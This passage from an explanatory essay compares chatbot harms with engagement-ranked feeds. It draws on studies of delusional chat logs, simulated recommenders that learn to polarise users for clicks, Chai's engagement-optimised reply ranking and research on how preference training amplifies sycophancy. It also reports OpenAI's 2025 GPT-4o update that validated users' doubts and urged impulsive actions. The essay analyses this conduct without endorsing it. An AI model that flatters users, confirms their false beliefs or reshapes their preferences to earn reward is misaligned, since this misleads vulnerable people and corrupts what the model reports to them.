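Li and colleagues add that tightening may make the process harder for outsiders to see, because far fewer people can see a private exchange than a public post. Lachman goes further, saying that personalised messages leave "no trace". This is too strong, since some of the lawsuits rely on thousands of saved messages.

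### Evidence from simulations and chat logs

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) simulated a situation much like the man's. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia. Another played a chatbot with one of six personas, which ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. The two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Across 300 of these conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

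No human took part, so the simulation cannot show that a person's beliefs would have changed. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to adopt its persona. They think similar behaviour could emerge over a long conversation, but the simulation doesn't show how often it would.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same loop in real conversations. They analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones from the user or the chatbot. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user.

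The user's delusional messages had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first and faded more slowly. Its effect on its own later messages took about two and a half turns to halve, which gave it time to build up as new delusional messages arrived. Averaged over the logs, this last effect roughly tripled the odds that a chatbot message would endorse a delusion. The chatbot's effect on the user raised the odds that a user's message would do so by about half.

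This finding gives the view mixed support. It suggests that the strongest influence in these logs was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies, rather than its adaptation to what the user had just said. In the man's case, the reply that dismissed his wife's opinion on the third turn could still be shaping the advice on the fifth. A feed has no close equivalent, because its videos come from different people who need not agree with one another. So conversation may well have a mechanism of its own, but it seems to depend more on the chatbot keeping to its earlier position than on constantly changing tactics, as Rosenberg's agent does.

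The study has serious limits. All 19 people had experienced fairly severe delusional episodes, and at least ten of them mostly used GPT-4o, so the results may not apply to other users or models. Mehta and colleagues could not run an experiment, because inducing delusions would be unethical, and the order of messages does not prove what caused them. If someone's illness is getting worse for other reasons, they may keep returning to the same subject, and the chatbot's messages will then appear to predict theirs.

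### What the loop needs besides conversation

Conversation supplies only part of Rosenberg's loop. Any reply may influence the man, his answer reveals how he reacted, and the next reply depends on that answer. The same happens when a chatbot helps a child with fractions. Whether the man's chatbot explains away Dana's favour or takes it seriously depends on its training and any instructions in the history, not on this back-and-forth.

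One way to tilt the replies is to give the model a hostile objective. A company could do this without changing the model's weights, by adding a sponsor's aim to the instructions at the start of every conversation. The product would also need a memory and some measure of success to find out over several months which appeals work on this particular man, as Rosenberg fears. By contrast, the families suing over users' deaths accuse the companies behind the chatbots of unsafe design, and do not claim that an advertiser or a government was steering the conversations.

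A chatbot's tendency to agree may be enough to lead a user into delusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who revises his beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even he could become dangerously confident in an outlandish belief by talking to a sycophantic chatbot. This could happen even when the chatbot made no false claims, or when the user knew it might be sycophantic. For example, a chatbot could mislead a tired man who feels excluded at work by telling him, truthfully, how common exclusion is, while leaving out how easily tired people misread a silence. The model shows that a spiral is possible under its assumptions, but it doesn't measure how often one happens to real people.

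A system's objective can also harm users without any conversation. *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, by Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, compared simulated agents trained on engagement with agents trained on a lonely user's long-term well-being. The agents trained on engagement favoured immediate relief and did not improve the underlying loneliness. This result depends on the simulation's assumption that repeated comfort is harmful. If that assumption is right, a feed of soothing videos could cause the same harm.

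Calling adaptive conversation manipulation doesn't settle whether the harm is new. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent, so a chatbot could manipulate a user even if nobody meant it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) considers incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and discusses recommendation systems as well as language models.

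The case for a new type of harm is strongest where the injury depends on replies to the user's own doubts. If the man had instead read five articles written in advance, they could not have addressed what his wife said or explained away Dana's favour. Lost sleep doesn't depend on such replies, so it gives this view little support.

Rosenberg wants regulators to consider banning platforms from "closing the loop" around users for persuasive purposes. The ban needs to be limited to persuasive purposes, because a ban on replies that respond to the user would prohibit all chatbots, including the one that tells the man to talk to Dana. But the limited ban might not cover a chatbot that has no sponsor and nothing to sell, and agrees with the man that Dana can't be trusted.

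## The view that chatbots continue what feeds began

Some critics of chatbots think AI companies are doing what social media companies did before them, only faster. On the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, Washington Post reporter Nitasha Tiku and host Paris Marx discussed the idea in *Chatbots Are Repeating Social Media's Harms*, an episode about AI companies "preying on users to drive engagement". The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 make part of the same argument.

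The argument for this view starts with how companies make money. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) links engagement ranking to platforms' advertising income, and even a chatbot company funded by subscriptions needs people to come back. Researchers at Chai Research, which runs a companion app, write that commercial chatbot companies will often try to maximise retention, the share of users who return after a given time. Such a company has the same reason as a social media platform to find out what brings people back, and it can do so in the same way, by testing changes on many users and keeping the ones that work.

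Both products also observe a user, infer something about him, adapt, and observe again. Li and colleagues connect this cycle to a theory of media use called reinforcing spirals, in which people choose what to watch partly because of their interests, and what they watch changes those interests and so affects their next choice. A man watching his tenth clip about family estrangement may have wanted such clips all along, or the first nine may have made him want more. A chatbot's last answer may likewise influence the user's next question. Li and colleagues add that these spirals don't always escalate.

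The same cycle can also help people, so critics object to companies tuning it for engagement rather than to the cycle itself. Feeds are the clearest example of how companies can do this.

### How a feed scores its posts

A feed can't carefully assess every post for every user, so it first selects a smaller set of candidates. Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023, and *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) describes three stages. The software fetches the best posts from several sources, ranks each one with a machine-learning model, and then filters out, for example, posts from people the user has blocked. X's code repository, *the algorithm*, describes a further step for notifications, in which a light model cuts a huge pool of candidates down to the most relevant and a heavier model predicts what the user will do with those.

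Xu and colleagues write the prediction in a general form:

p = f(v, H, E; θ)

Here p is the probability that a user will engage with post v, given his past behaviour H and the current context E. θ stands for the model's weights, as in the formula for a chatbot's replies.

The ranking model makes a separate prediction for each action the user might take. Twitter's model made 15 of them for every post, according to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an independent guide to the code. The software then multiplies each probability by a number that reflects how much the action counts, and adds up the results:

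score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

The w's are also called weights, but they are different from the weights inside the model. They form a short list that a person can read and edit. The probabilities depend on the user and the post, while the published list gives one value for each action.

A former Facebook data scientist found some of these values in a file that came with the code. Taken at face value, they made a reply worth 27 reposts and a like worth half a repost, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics notes in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*. Twitter later revised the list to 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click through to someone's profile, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

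Suppose the man who quarrelled with his brother opens X, and the software has three posts to rank: a friend's holiday photo, a stranger's claim that nobody owes their family anything, and a woman's account of making up with her sister after ten years. The probabilities below are invented, and the example uses only four of the 15 actions.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Profile click | Score if a reply counts 27 | Score if a reply counts 13.5 |
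|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 40% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| "You owe your family nothing" | 4% | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1.51 | 0.84 |
| Making up with a sister | 10% | 3% | 1% | 7% | 1.19 | 1.06 |

With the older value of 27 for a reply, the stranger's claim scores (0.5 × 0.04) + (1 × 0.02) + (27 × 0.05) + (12 × 0.01) = 1.51 and ranks first. Almost all of that score comes from the one-in-twenty chance that the man will reply, and the formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one. If the value of a reply falls to 13.5 and nothing else changes, the story about the sisters moves to the top. If it falls to 5, even the holiday photo ranks above the stranger's claim.

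To decide how much a reply should count in the formula, a company can run a live experiment that compares a feed with a reply weight of 27 to one with a weight of 13.5. It can judge the feeds by whatever it wants to increase, such as return visits. Live tests have given platforms good reason to keep ranking by engagement. El Malki and colleagues report that users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day in November 2021. When Meta tried partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

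Published code reveals only some of this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes Twitter's system as a standard engagement predictor, of the kind most large platforms use, but notes that the system learned to rank posts from user data the company couldn't release. Outsiders also disagreed about the values they could see. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* reproduces an early reading of the code in which a like boosts a post thirty times as much as a reply, almost the reverse of the other list. X's newer ranker keeps the basic design, making about sixty predictions for each post and adding them up with a weight for each, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

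### How a feed adapts within a session

People who think adaptive conversation is a new type of harm emphasise that a chatbot responds to one person, turn by turn. A feed does something similar whenever its record of the user's behaviour changes during a session.

Short videos make this easy to see because each one produces a reaction within seconds. Suppose the man skips a cooking clip on TikTok and watches two clips about estranged brothers to the end. TikTok's software records all three reactions, and a third clip about brothers now scores higher than it would have before. If he spends 15 seconds on each video, the software collects 40 reactions in ten minutes, while he might send a chatbot six or seven messages in the same time. Each message reveals far more about him than a skipped video does, but the feed's software can test its predictions about him more often.

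A user's recent behaviour can also affect which posts the software retrieves for ranking. It does so in X's newer code, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, though the model also keeps a longer-lasting picture of each user. A company can also retrain the ranking model on the latest data. The more often it does so, the sooner the reactions of one evening's viewers affect what other people see.

Some feeds now respond to words as well. The Meta system that Xu and colleagues describe gives each candidate post a second score for how well it fits the user's stated wishes, which is negative if the post conflicts with them. It removes posts that fall below a threshold and ranks the rest by a blend of the two scores:

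final score = α × fit with stated wishes + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

The company chooses α, the weight given to the user's request relative to predicted engagement when ordering the remaining posts. At zero, the request would have no effect, and at one, predicted engagement would have none. The system also writes short explanations of why it is showing a post, so it answers the user in a limited way.

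### Recommenders that gain by changing their users

A recommender that tries to predict clicks can improve by learning a user's tastes more accurately or by changing those tastes so that they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call the second "auto-induced distributional shift", which means a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. Such a change can be good, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer collisions. But a news feed can score equally well on accuracy whether it has learned its readers' tastes or made them more predictable.

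Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that found such a strategy. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. They also built in a form of polarisation, based on research about social media. Whenever the recommender showed a partisan user an article from the opposing side, the user became more likely to click on articles from their own side.

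The recommender learned to work in stages. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session estimating their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which pushed them further left. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, because nothing it showed him changed his tastes. The same stages appeared with users it had not encountered in training.

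This behaviour resembles what the previous view treats as special to chatbots. Although it wrote no text, the recommender learned its strategy from a small population of users and then applied it, without further training, to one user at a time, choosing each move based on that user's last reaction. But the manipulation increased its reward very little. A much simpler recommender, which chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best, received similar rewards. A company could probably have had most of those clicks without polarising anyone, though training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy.

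Measuring engagement alone can hide this kind of change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes could drift, and who chose less randomly once they had acquired certain tastes. A recommender that considered only the next choice earned an engagement score of 5.71. One trained to maximise long-run engagement earned 7.49, but it shifted users' tastes much further from where they had started. When the same choices were scored by users' original tastes, the first recommender scored 1.99 and the second −0.08, which means the second led users to choose things that would have been worth almost nothing to them at the start.

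When Carroll and colleagues penalised the long-run recommender for such shifts, its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score by users' original tastes rose to 6.21. They don't claim that original tastes are always the right standard, since people change their minds for good reasons, so they also scored the recommender by the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations. The penalty improved that score too.

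Krueger and colleagues found that making a recommender short-sighted can fail as a safeguard. They designed a game in which a learner gains half a point by defecting now but loses a whole point in the next round. Learners trained only on the current round's reward almost always defected, as intended. They then trained many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the learners often gave up the immediate gain for the later one, because the selection process rewarded foresight even though their own training did not.

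The researchers saw a similar effect in a toy news recommender, where showing an article raised interest in its topic and people came back more often if they liked the top story. When they selected among 20 recommenders in this way, predictions improved faster, and the users' interests and the mix of users also shifted faster. A company that keeps whichever version of its feed wins a live experiment is also selecting, so it might favour versions that change their users, even if it trained each ranking model only to predict the next click. The same could happen at a chatbot company that keeps whichever version brings the most people back after a month.

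All three groups of researchers built simulations in which a system could gain by changing its users. Their results show what optimisation can do in that situation, but none of them measured how often commercial feeds do it. Carroll and colleagues said in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. Even so, the theory weakens the claim that conversation created the problem. Kirk and colleagues warn that a chatbot might shape its users' preferences to gain reward, and researchers had worked out a version of that danger for feeds several years earlier.

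### The Chai Research experiments

The most detailed public example of a company optimising a chatbot for engagement is Chai Research. In 2023 its app had millions of daily users, who talked to chatbots that played friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to make those chatbots hold people's attention for longer.

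The researchers started with GPT-J, a 2021 language model with six billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a second, smaller model to predict whether a reply would keep the user engaged. Paying people to label millions of replies would have been slow and expensive, so they based the labels on what users did. One version counted a reply as engaging if the user went on to send more messages, and another did so unless the user pressed a button to ask for a different reply. The researchers could draw on the company's dataset of 50 million partial conversations.

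When a user sent a message, GPT-J wrote four possible replies. The smaller model scored each one by predicting how the user would react, and the app sent the reply with the highest score. GPT-J's own weights did not change. Chai had put a small ranking system inside a chatbot, and it selected replies much as a feed selects posts.

Irvine and colleagues tested the system by assigning separate groups of real users to the chatbot with or without the scoring model. They usually compared the average length of conversations over the next twelve hours. In one comparison, a scoring model trained on 12 million replies to predict whether the conversation would continue made conversations about 51% longer. A model trained on the same number of replies to predict whether the user would ask for a different reply made them about 21% longer.

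A longer experiment followed new users for thirty days, with at least 10,000 people in each group. It compared three scoring models with the plain chatbot:

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

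These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 users of the plain chatbot had still been active on day 30, a 30% increase would have raised that number to 13.

The model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring users back. A company that wants to keep subscribers may therefore have little reason to prolong every chat, and looking only at conversation length could miss signs of engagement optimisation. Retention rose most when the app also avoided replies that users disliked, as one would expect if the product had simply improved. The results for star ratings suggest the same. Training the scoring model to spot replies likely to get four stars, the top rating, made no clear difference to conversation length, whereas training it to avoid the worst-rated replies lengthened conversations by nearly a tenth.

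The paper reports its results carelessly. Its abstract claims that conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest increase in its results is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a better version of GPT-J. A few places have the letter X instead of a number. More importantly for the question of harm, Irvine and colleagues didn't measure users' mood, sleep, loneliness or dependence on the app. They showed that a chatbot company could raise engagement by choosing replies according to users' reactions, and that at least one company did so. They didn't show that this hurt anyone, or that makers of general assistants do the same.

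Irvine and colleagues hoped to go further, with a "fly-wheel" that would use recent conversations to retrain the chatbot and the scoring model in turn. A year later, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) used a measure of engagement even closer to those of social media: the average time spent per visiting user. It compared chatbots by dividing a test group's average by a control group's.

### Selecting posts and composing replies

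The main reply to the continuity view is that a feed can only select from existing content. Even the Meta system that takes spoken requests has this limit. Xu and colleagues treat a recommendation for a post that isn't in the catalogue as an error, and they restrict the language model to items the platform can serve. Chai's system also selected from four candidates, but GPT-J had written all of them in answer to what the user had just said.

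A defender of the continuity view can answer that the catalogue is very large and that people's troubles are less individual than they feel. Many people have fallen out with a brother, for example, and some have made videos about it. Chai's results suggest how much selection can achieve. Conversations grew about 14% longer when Irvine and colleagues let the scoring model choose from 16 replies instead of four, and a feed chooses from far more than 16 posts. The comparison is loose, though, because all 16 replies addressed the user's last message, while a feed may have no video that does, even if it has a million about brothers.

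Generated content would narrow the gap further. If software can make videos cheaply, a platform could produce fifty versions of a clip about brothers and inheritance and use its ranking model to find the one that holds this man's attention. That may be as much tailoring as a feed needs to cause harms such as lost sleep, and perhaps more. It would still not address the office worker's doubt about Dana's favour. A platform could make a clip that did if he typed the details into his feed, but it would then be answering him, as a chatbot does.

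## The view that agreement and vulnerability explain the harm, not engagement

On this view, the worst outcomes occur when an agreeable system meets a person in difficulty, and the pursuit of engagement isn't needed to explain them. The office worker is already suspicious and his chatbot tends to agree with people, so it could tell him that Dana only covered his shift to keep up appearances even if nobody had tried to hold his attention.

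Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism of this kind for "AI psychosis", a loose name for delusions that appear or worsen during intensive chatbot use. They suggest that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to state falsehoods as fact, though they call this mechanism provisional. If engagement isn't needed to explain the harm, the sycophancy must come from something else, most likely preference training.

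### How preference training produces agreement

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the office worker's first message. Reply A says his colleagues do seem to be shutting him out. Reply B says people often stop talking when someone walks in, and suggests he ask his colleagues about it.

The model that developers train to predict such choices, called a reward model, gives every reply a score, r. The gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a rater will choose one reply over the other. The usual formula is called the Bradley-Terry model:

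P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If 55 out of 100 raters choose A, the gap that fits their choices is ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

When developers adjust the chatbot to score well, they also penalise it for straying too far from how it wrote before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. With only two possible replies, this gives:

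odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(β × 0.20)

If the chatbot was equally likely to write either reply before training and β is 10, training raises the odds of A from even to about 7.4 to 1. The chatbot now agrees with the man 88% of the time, although the raters preferred A only 55% of the time. Training has in effect multiplied the chatbot's odds by the raters' odds, 55 to 45, ten times. The table uses the same 55% preference with other starting points and other illustrative values of β.

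| Chance of agreeing before training | After, if β = 5 | After, if β = 10 | After, if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 20% | 41% | 65% | 93% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |

The bottom row resembles a question the chatbot already answers confidently, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. Moderate training adds little sycophancy there. But the chatbot has no settled answer about why three people in a kitchen stopped talking, so a slight preference among raters could have a large effect.

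Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, because it spares the user embarrassment, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues point out that this bias need not favour one side of a debate. The same reward model can favour agreeing with a user who thinks his colleagues are hostile and with one who thinks they are wonderful. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) starts from the same premise, that a reward model can absorb raters' biases and further training can amplify them.

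To see how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers had a chatbot write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, that reply agreed with the user more often on those questions as the number of replies grew, and less often on the others. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy when raters reward correction. However, raters could check the answers to these questions, and they can't check whether Dana is sincere.

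In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the rollout.

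This supports the view that approval alone can make a chatbot sycophantic, since a thumbs-up does not measure how long a user stays. But OpenAI says its trials also consider "usage patterns", so engagement may have helped the update pass. The update was also too short-lived to explain Stein-Erik Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT that summer, although the lawsuits accuse other versions of GPT-4o of sycophancy.

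### A belief and an affirming partner

In the rare psychiatric phenomenon of *folie à deux*, one person's delusion spreads to someone close to them. Dohnány and colleagues use the term "technological *folie à deux*" for a loop between a user and a chatbot. They also simulated paranoid conversations between two copies of a language model.

The office worker says that his colleagues may be against him, and the chatbot agrees. He takes this as a second opinion from something knowledgeable and impartial, though it is largely his own interpretation in better prose. He becomes more confident and states his suspicion more firmly. The context window now contains both his firmer statement and the chatbot's earlier agreement, which make a stronger reply more likely.

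Dohnány and colleagues think this could happen to anyone in a mild form, but give several reasons to expect worse in people with mental health conditions. People with psychosis are prone to forming confident beliefs on little evidence. People with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and then have fewer conversations with people who might disagree. Loneliness, which is more common among people with psychiatric diagnoses, may also lead to longer chats. Two of the researchers report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at mental health clinics in Britain. Dohnány and colleagues describe many aspects of their account as speculative, though, and don't know how common the loop is.

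The mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues makes it easier to isolate the role of agreement, because its chatbot's only aim is to validate the user's latest statement. A simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she voices an opinion, and the chatbot replies with evidence. Some replies are impartial, but in sycophantic ones the chatbot picks or invents whatever evidence best supports what she just said. The user assumes that every reply is impartial, and each one multiplies her odds for the claim it supports by 1.5. If she receives twelve more replies for the false claim than against it, she therefore goes from even odds to over 99% confidence in it.

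With a wholly impartial chatbot, very few users became that confident of the false claim within 100 rounds. When every reply was sycophantic, half of them did, because whichever opinion they voiced first tended to grow stronger. Even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, did less damage than the sycophantic one because the user's next message did not reinforce its errors.

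This supports the claim that agreement can do harm without an engagement target, but it complicates the claim about vulnerability. The simulated user has no illness and reasons perfectly from what she assumes about the chatbot. Vulnerability may affect how quickly someone reaches a dangerous level of confidence. Under the same rules, a user who initially gives the false claim a 10% chance needs 17 more replies for it than against it, while an undecided user needs 12. If the undecided user jumped to conclusions and let each reply triple her odds, she would need only five.

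### Doubts that the chatbot is the cause

Some researchers doubt that chatbots cause psychosis at all. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) use phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, to argue that the term "AI psychosis" is applied to people with quite different conditions because their delusions involve the same technology. Delusions have long featured the machines of their day. In 1810, for instance, a doctor described a patient who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him.

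Nielsen and Osler also argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, one might expect many more cases, given how many people use them. They think it more likely that chatbots aggravate existing problems, and that some people use them so intensely because they were already vulnerable. They say "AI-induced psychosis" risks being as crude a label as "job loss psychosis". They also object to the comparison with *folie à deux*, because that traditionally begins with a person who has a psychosis, and a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on.

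The argument from numbers is evidence against a large effect on healthy people, but it could easily miss a small effect or one confined to people already at risk. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, cites this estimate and cautions that it has not been peer reviewed. The estimate also doesn't distinguish people who were already ill before they started using ChatGPT. In the case the report describes, the psychosis was attributed to a substance, and the chatbot corroborated the delusions.

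Joe Simpson, one of the forensic psychiatrists Frances and colleagues interviewed, compares the problem to the long debate over cannabis and psychosis, in which it is hard to tell whether the drug use led to the illness or the illness led to the drug use. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* says that chatbots may shape the onset or form of a psychotic experience, but makes no claim about cause.

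The evidence for prior vulnerability also has weaknesses. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) notes that many people in reported cases had existing mental health conditions. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review, describes a recurring path from practical questions to personal ones and then to a self-reinforcing loop, but its cases come largely from the media. Journalists may not have access to full medical histories, and someone without a diagnosis may already have been becoming ill.

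Even if a person has a clear history of illness, the chatbot may still have contributed to the harm, just as traffic may put a man in hospital who already had asthma when he moved next to a busy road. Nielsen and Osler similarly suggest that a person who keeps talking to an affirming chatbot may lose touch with the world he shares with others, while the conversation makes him feel that he is still in it. The chatbot largely follows his lead, unlike friends, who have their own views and sometimes resist his.

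### The companies' defence and the plaintiffs' reply

OpenAI's defence draws partly on prior illness. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company says that its response to the Raine family's suit includes "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and life circumstances, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says of the coordinated cases that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

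OpenAI cites its terms to support its claim that Adam misused ChatGPT. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, these prohibit asking for advice about self-harm and tell users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. This is a weak answer to a claim about vulnerable users, because a suicidal teenager is likely to bring up suicide, and a rule against doing so doesn't make ChatGPT's reply any safer.

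OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company's goal is not to hold people's attention, and that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people accomplish what they came to do. The same post announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. But OpenAI does track one form of engagement, whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats it as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. Someone who depends on ChatGPT unhealthily will also return every day. The post states OpenAI's goal but doesn't prove what training rewarded.

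The plaintiffs reply that a company should design for the vulnerable people it can expect to have as users. PC Gamer reported that Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and objected to its claim that Adam had broken the terms of use. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls the broader claim in the coordinated cases "sycophantic design", meaning that a system built to please its users is likely to do catastrophic harm to some vulnerable ones by confirming what they already believe. On this reasoning, the company should have planned for the risk that some users would be ill.

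OpenAI's statements give this argument some support. In May 2025 it wrote that it had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". In August it acknowledged that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Neither statement shows that OpenAI foresaw a death.

The legal route is also uncertain. Product liability law covers products rather than services, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". In the Garcia case, the court treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product because the claims concerned particular design features. National Law Review adds that it may be hard to show a design defect when nobody can trace a reply to a specific piece of programming. A claim about sycophancy could avoid part of this difficulty, because plaintiffs could point to the rewards used in training and the lack of a pre-release test for sycophancy,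 without having to prove that OpenAI wanted anyone to stay online.

### An assistant with no engagement target

Suppose a public health service offers a free chatbot with no advertising or subscriptions. The service doesn't count return visits, and it ends every chat after half an hour. It trains the chatbot on raters' choices between pairs of replies, and 55% of raters prefer the reply that agrees with the user. The office worker might get the same reply about Dana from this chatbot.

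Banning engagement targets would do little to prevent this. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply endorses a user's false belief. This requires software that can recognise agreement, which is difficult when a reply only implies it or leaves out the contrary evidence.

If this view is right, chatbots are better compared with other sources of uncritical agreement than with feeds as competitors for attention. Chandra and colleagues mention subordinates who flatter a powerful boss, and teenage friends who repeatedly validate each other's negative thoughts and become more anxious and depressed. A feed could also be such a source if it showed the office worker hundreds of commenters who shared his suspicion. It would then harm him by affirming the suspicion, however little time he spent on the feed.

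The view explains some of the other alleged harms less well, such as Character.AI's chatbots insulting users. It is also more convincing as a claim that engagement isn't necessary for harm than as a claim that engagement makes no difference. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that people may choose to spend more time with chatbots that validate them. If so, a company that chooses between versions by how often users return may favour sycophancy without intending to. Nielsen and Osler cite GPT-5, which OpenAI made less agreeable after public criticism and then friendlier again within weeks, when users complained that it was cold. They take this as a sign that OpenAI prioritised engagement and revenue, though it may simply have been responding to the complaints.

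The length of a conversation matters too, even if agreement causes the harm. In Chandra and colleagues' model, an undecided user needs at least twelve replies to become 99% confident of something false. The health service's half-hour limit might end the chat before then, while a chatbot that persuaded the user to stay would expose the user to more sycophantic replies.

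## Whether chatbots try to keep people talking

If long conversations add to the harm a sycophantic chatbot can do, it matters whether chatbots prolong them and whether anyone intended them to. There is good evidence that companies want people to come back. The evidence that they trained chatbots to make people return is more mixed, and the evidence that chatbots discourage people from leaving comes mostly from companion apps.

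### What the companies want

Chai Research, which makes a companion app, has published its attempts to make conversations longer. OpenAI says it isn't trying to hold people's attention, though it tracks whether they return.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the reporters that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. He said this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why use mattered if the research was impressive. By April 2025, OpenAI treated the rate at which people came back each day or week as an important measure of success.

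That October, Turley told all staff that OpenAI faced more competitive pressure than ever and that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can meet such a target by attracting new people, without keeping anyone online for longer. OpenAI's spokesperson described the aim as "healthy engagement". OpenAI wants return visits, but this reporting doesn't show that it wants longer conversations.

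Some OpenAI employees had worried years earlier about the aim of keeping people talking. In 2020, when Replika was using OpenAI's technology, Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI's policy research team tested the technology's answers to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, which sometimes included disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

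### GPT-4o, from success to removal

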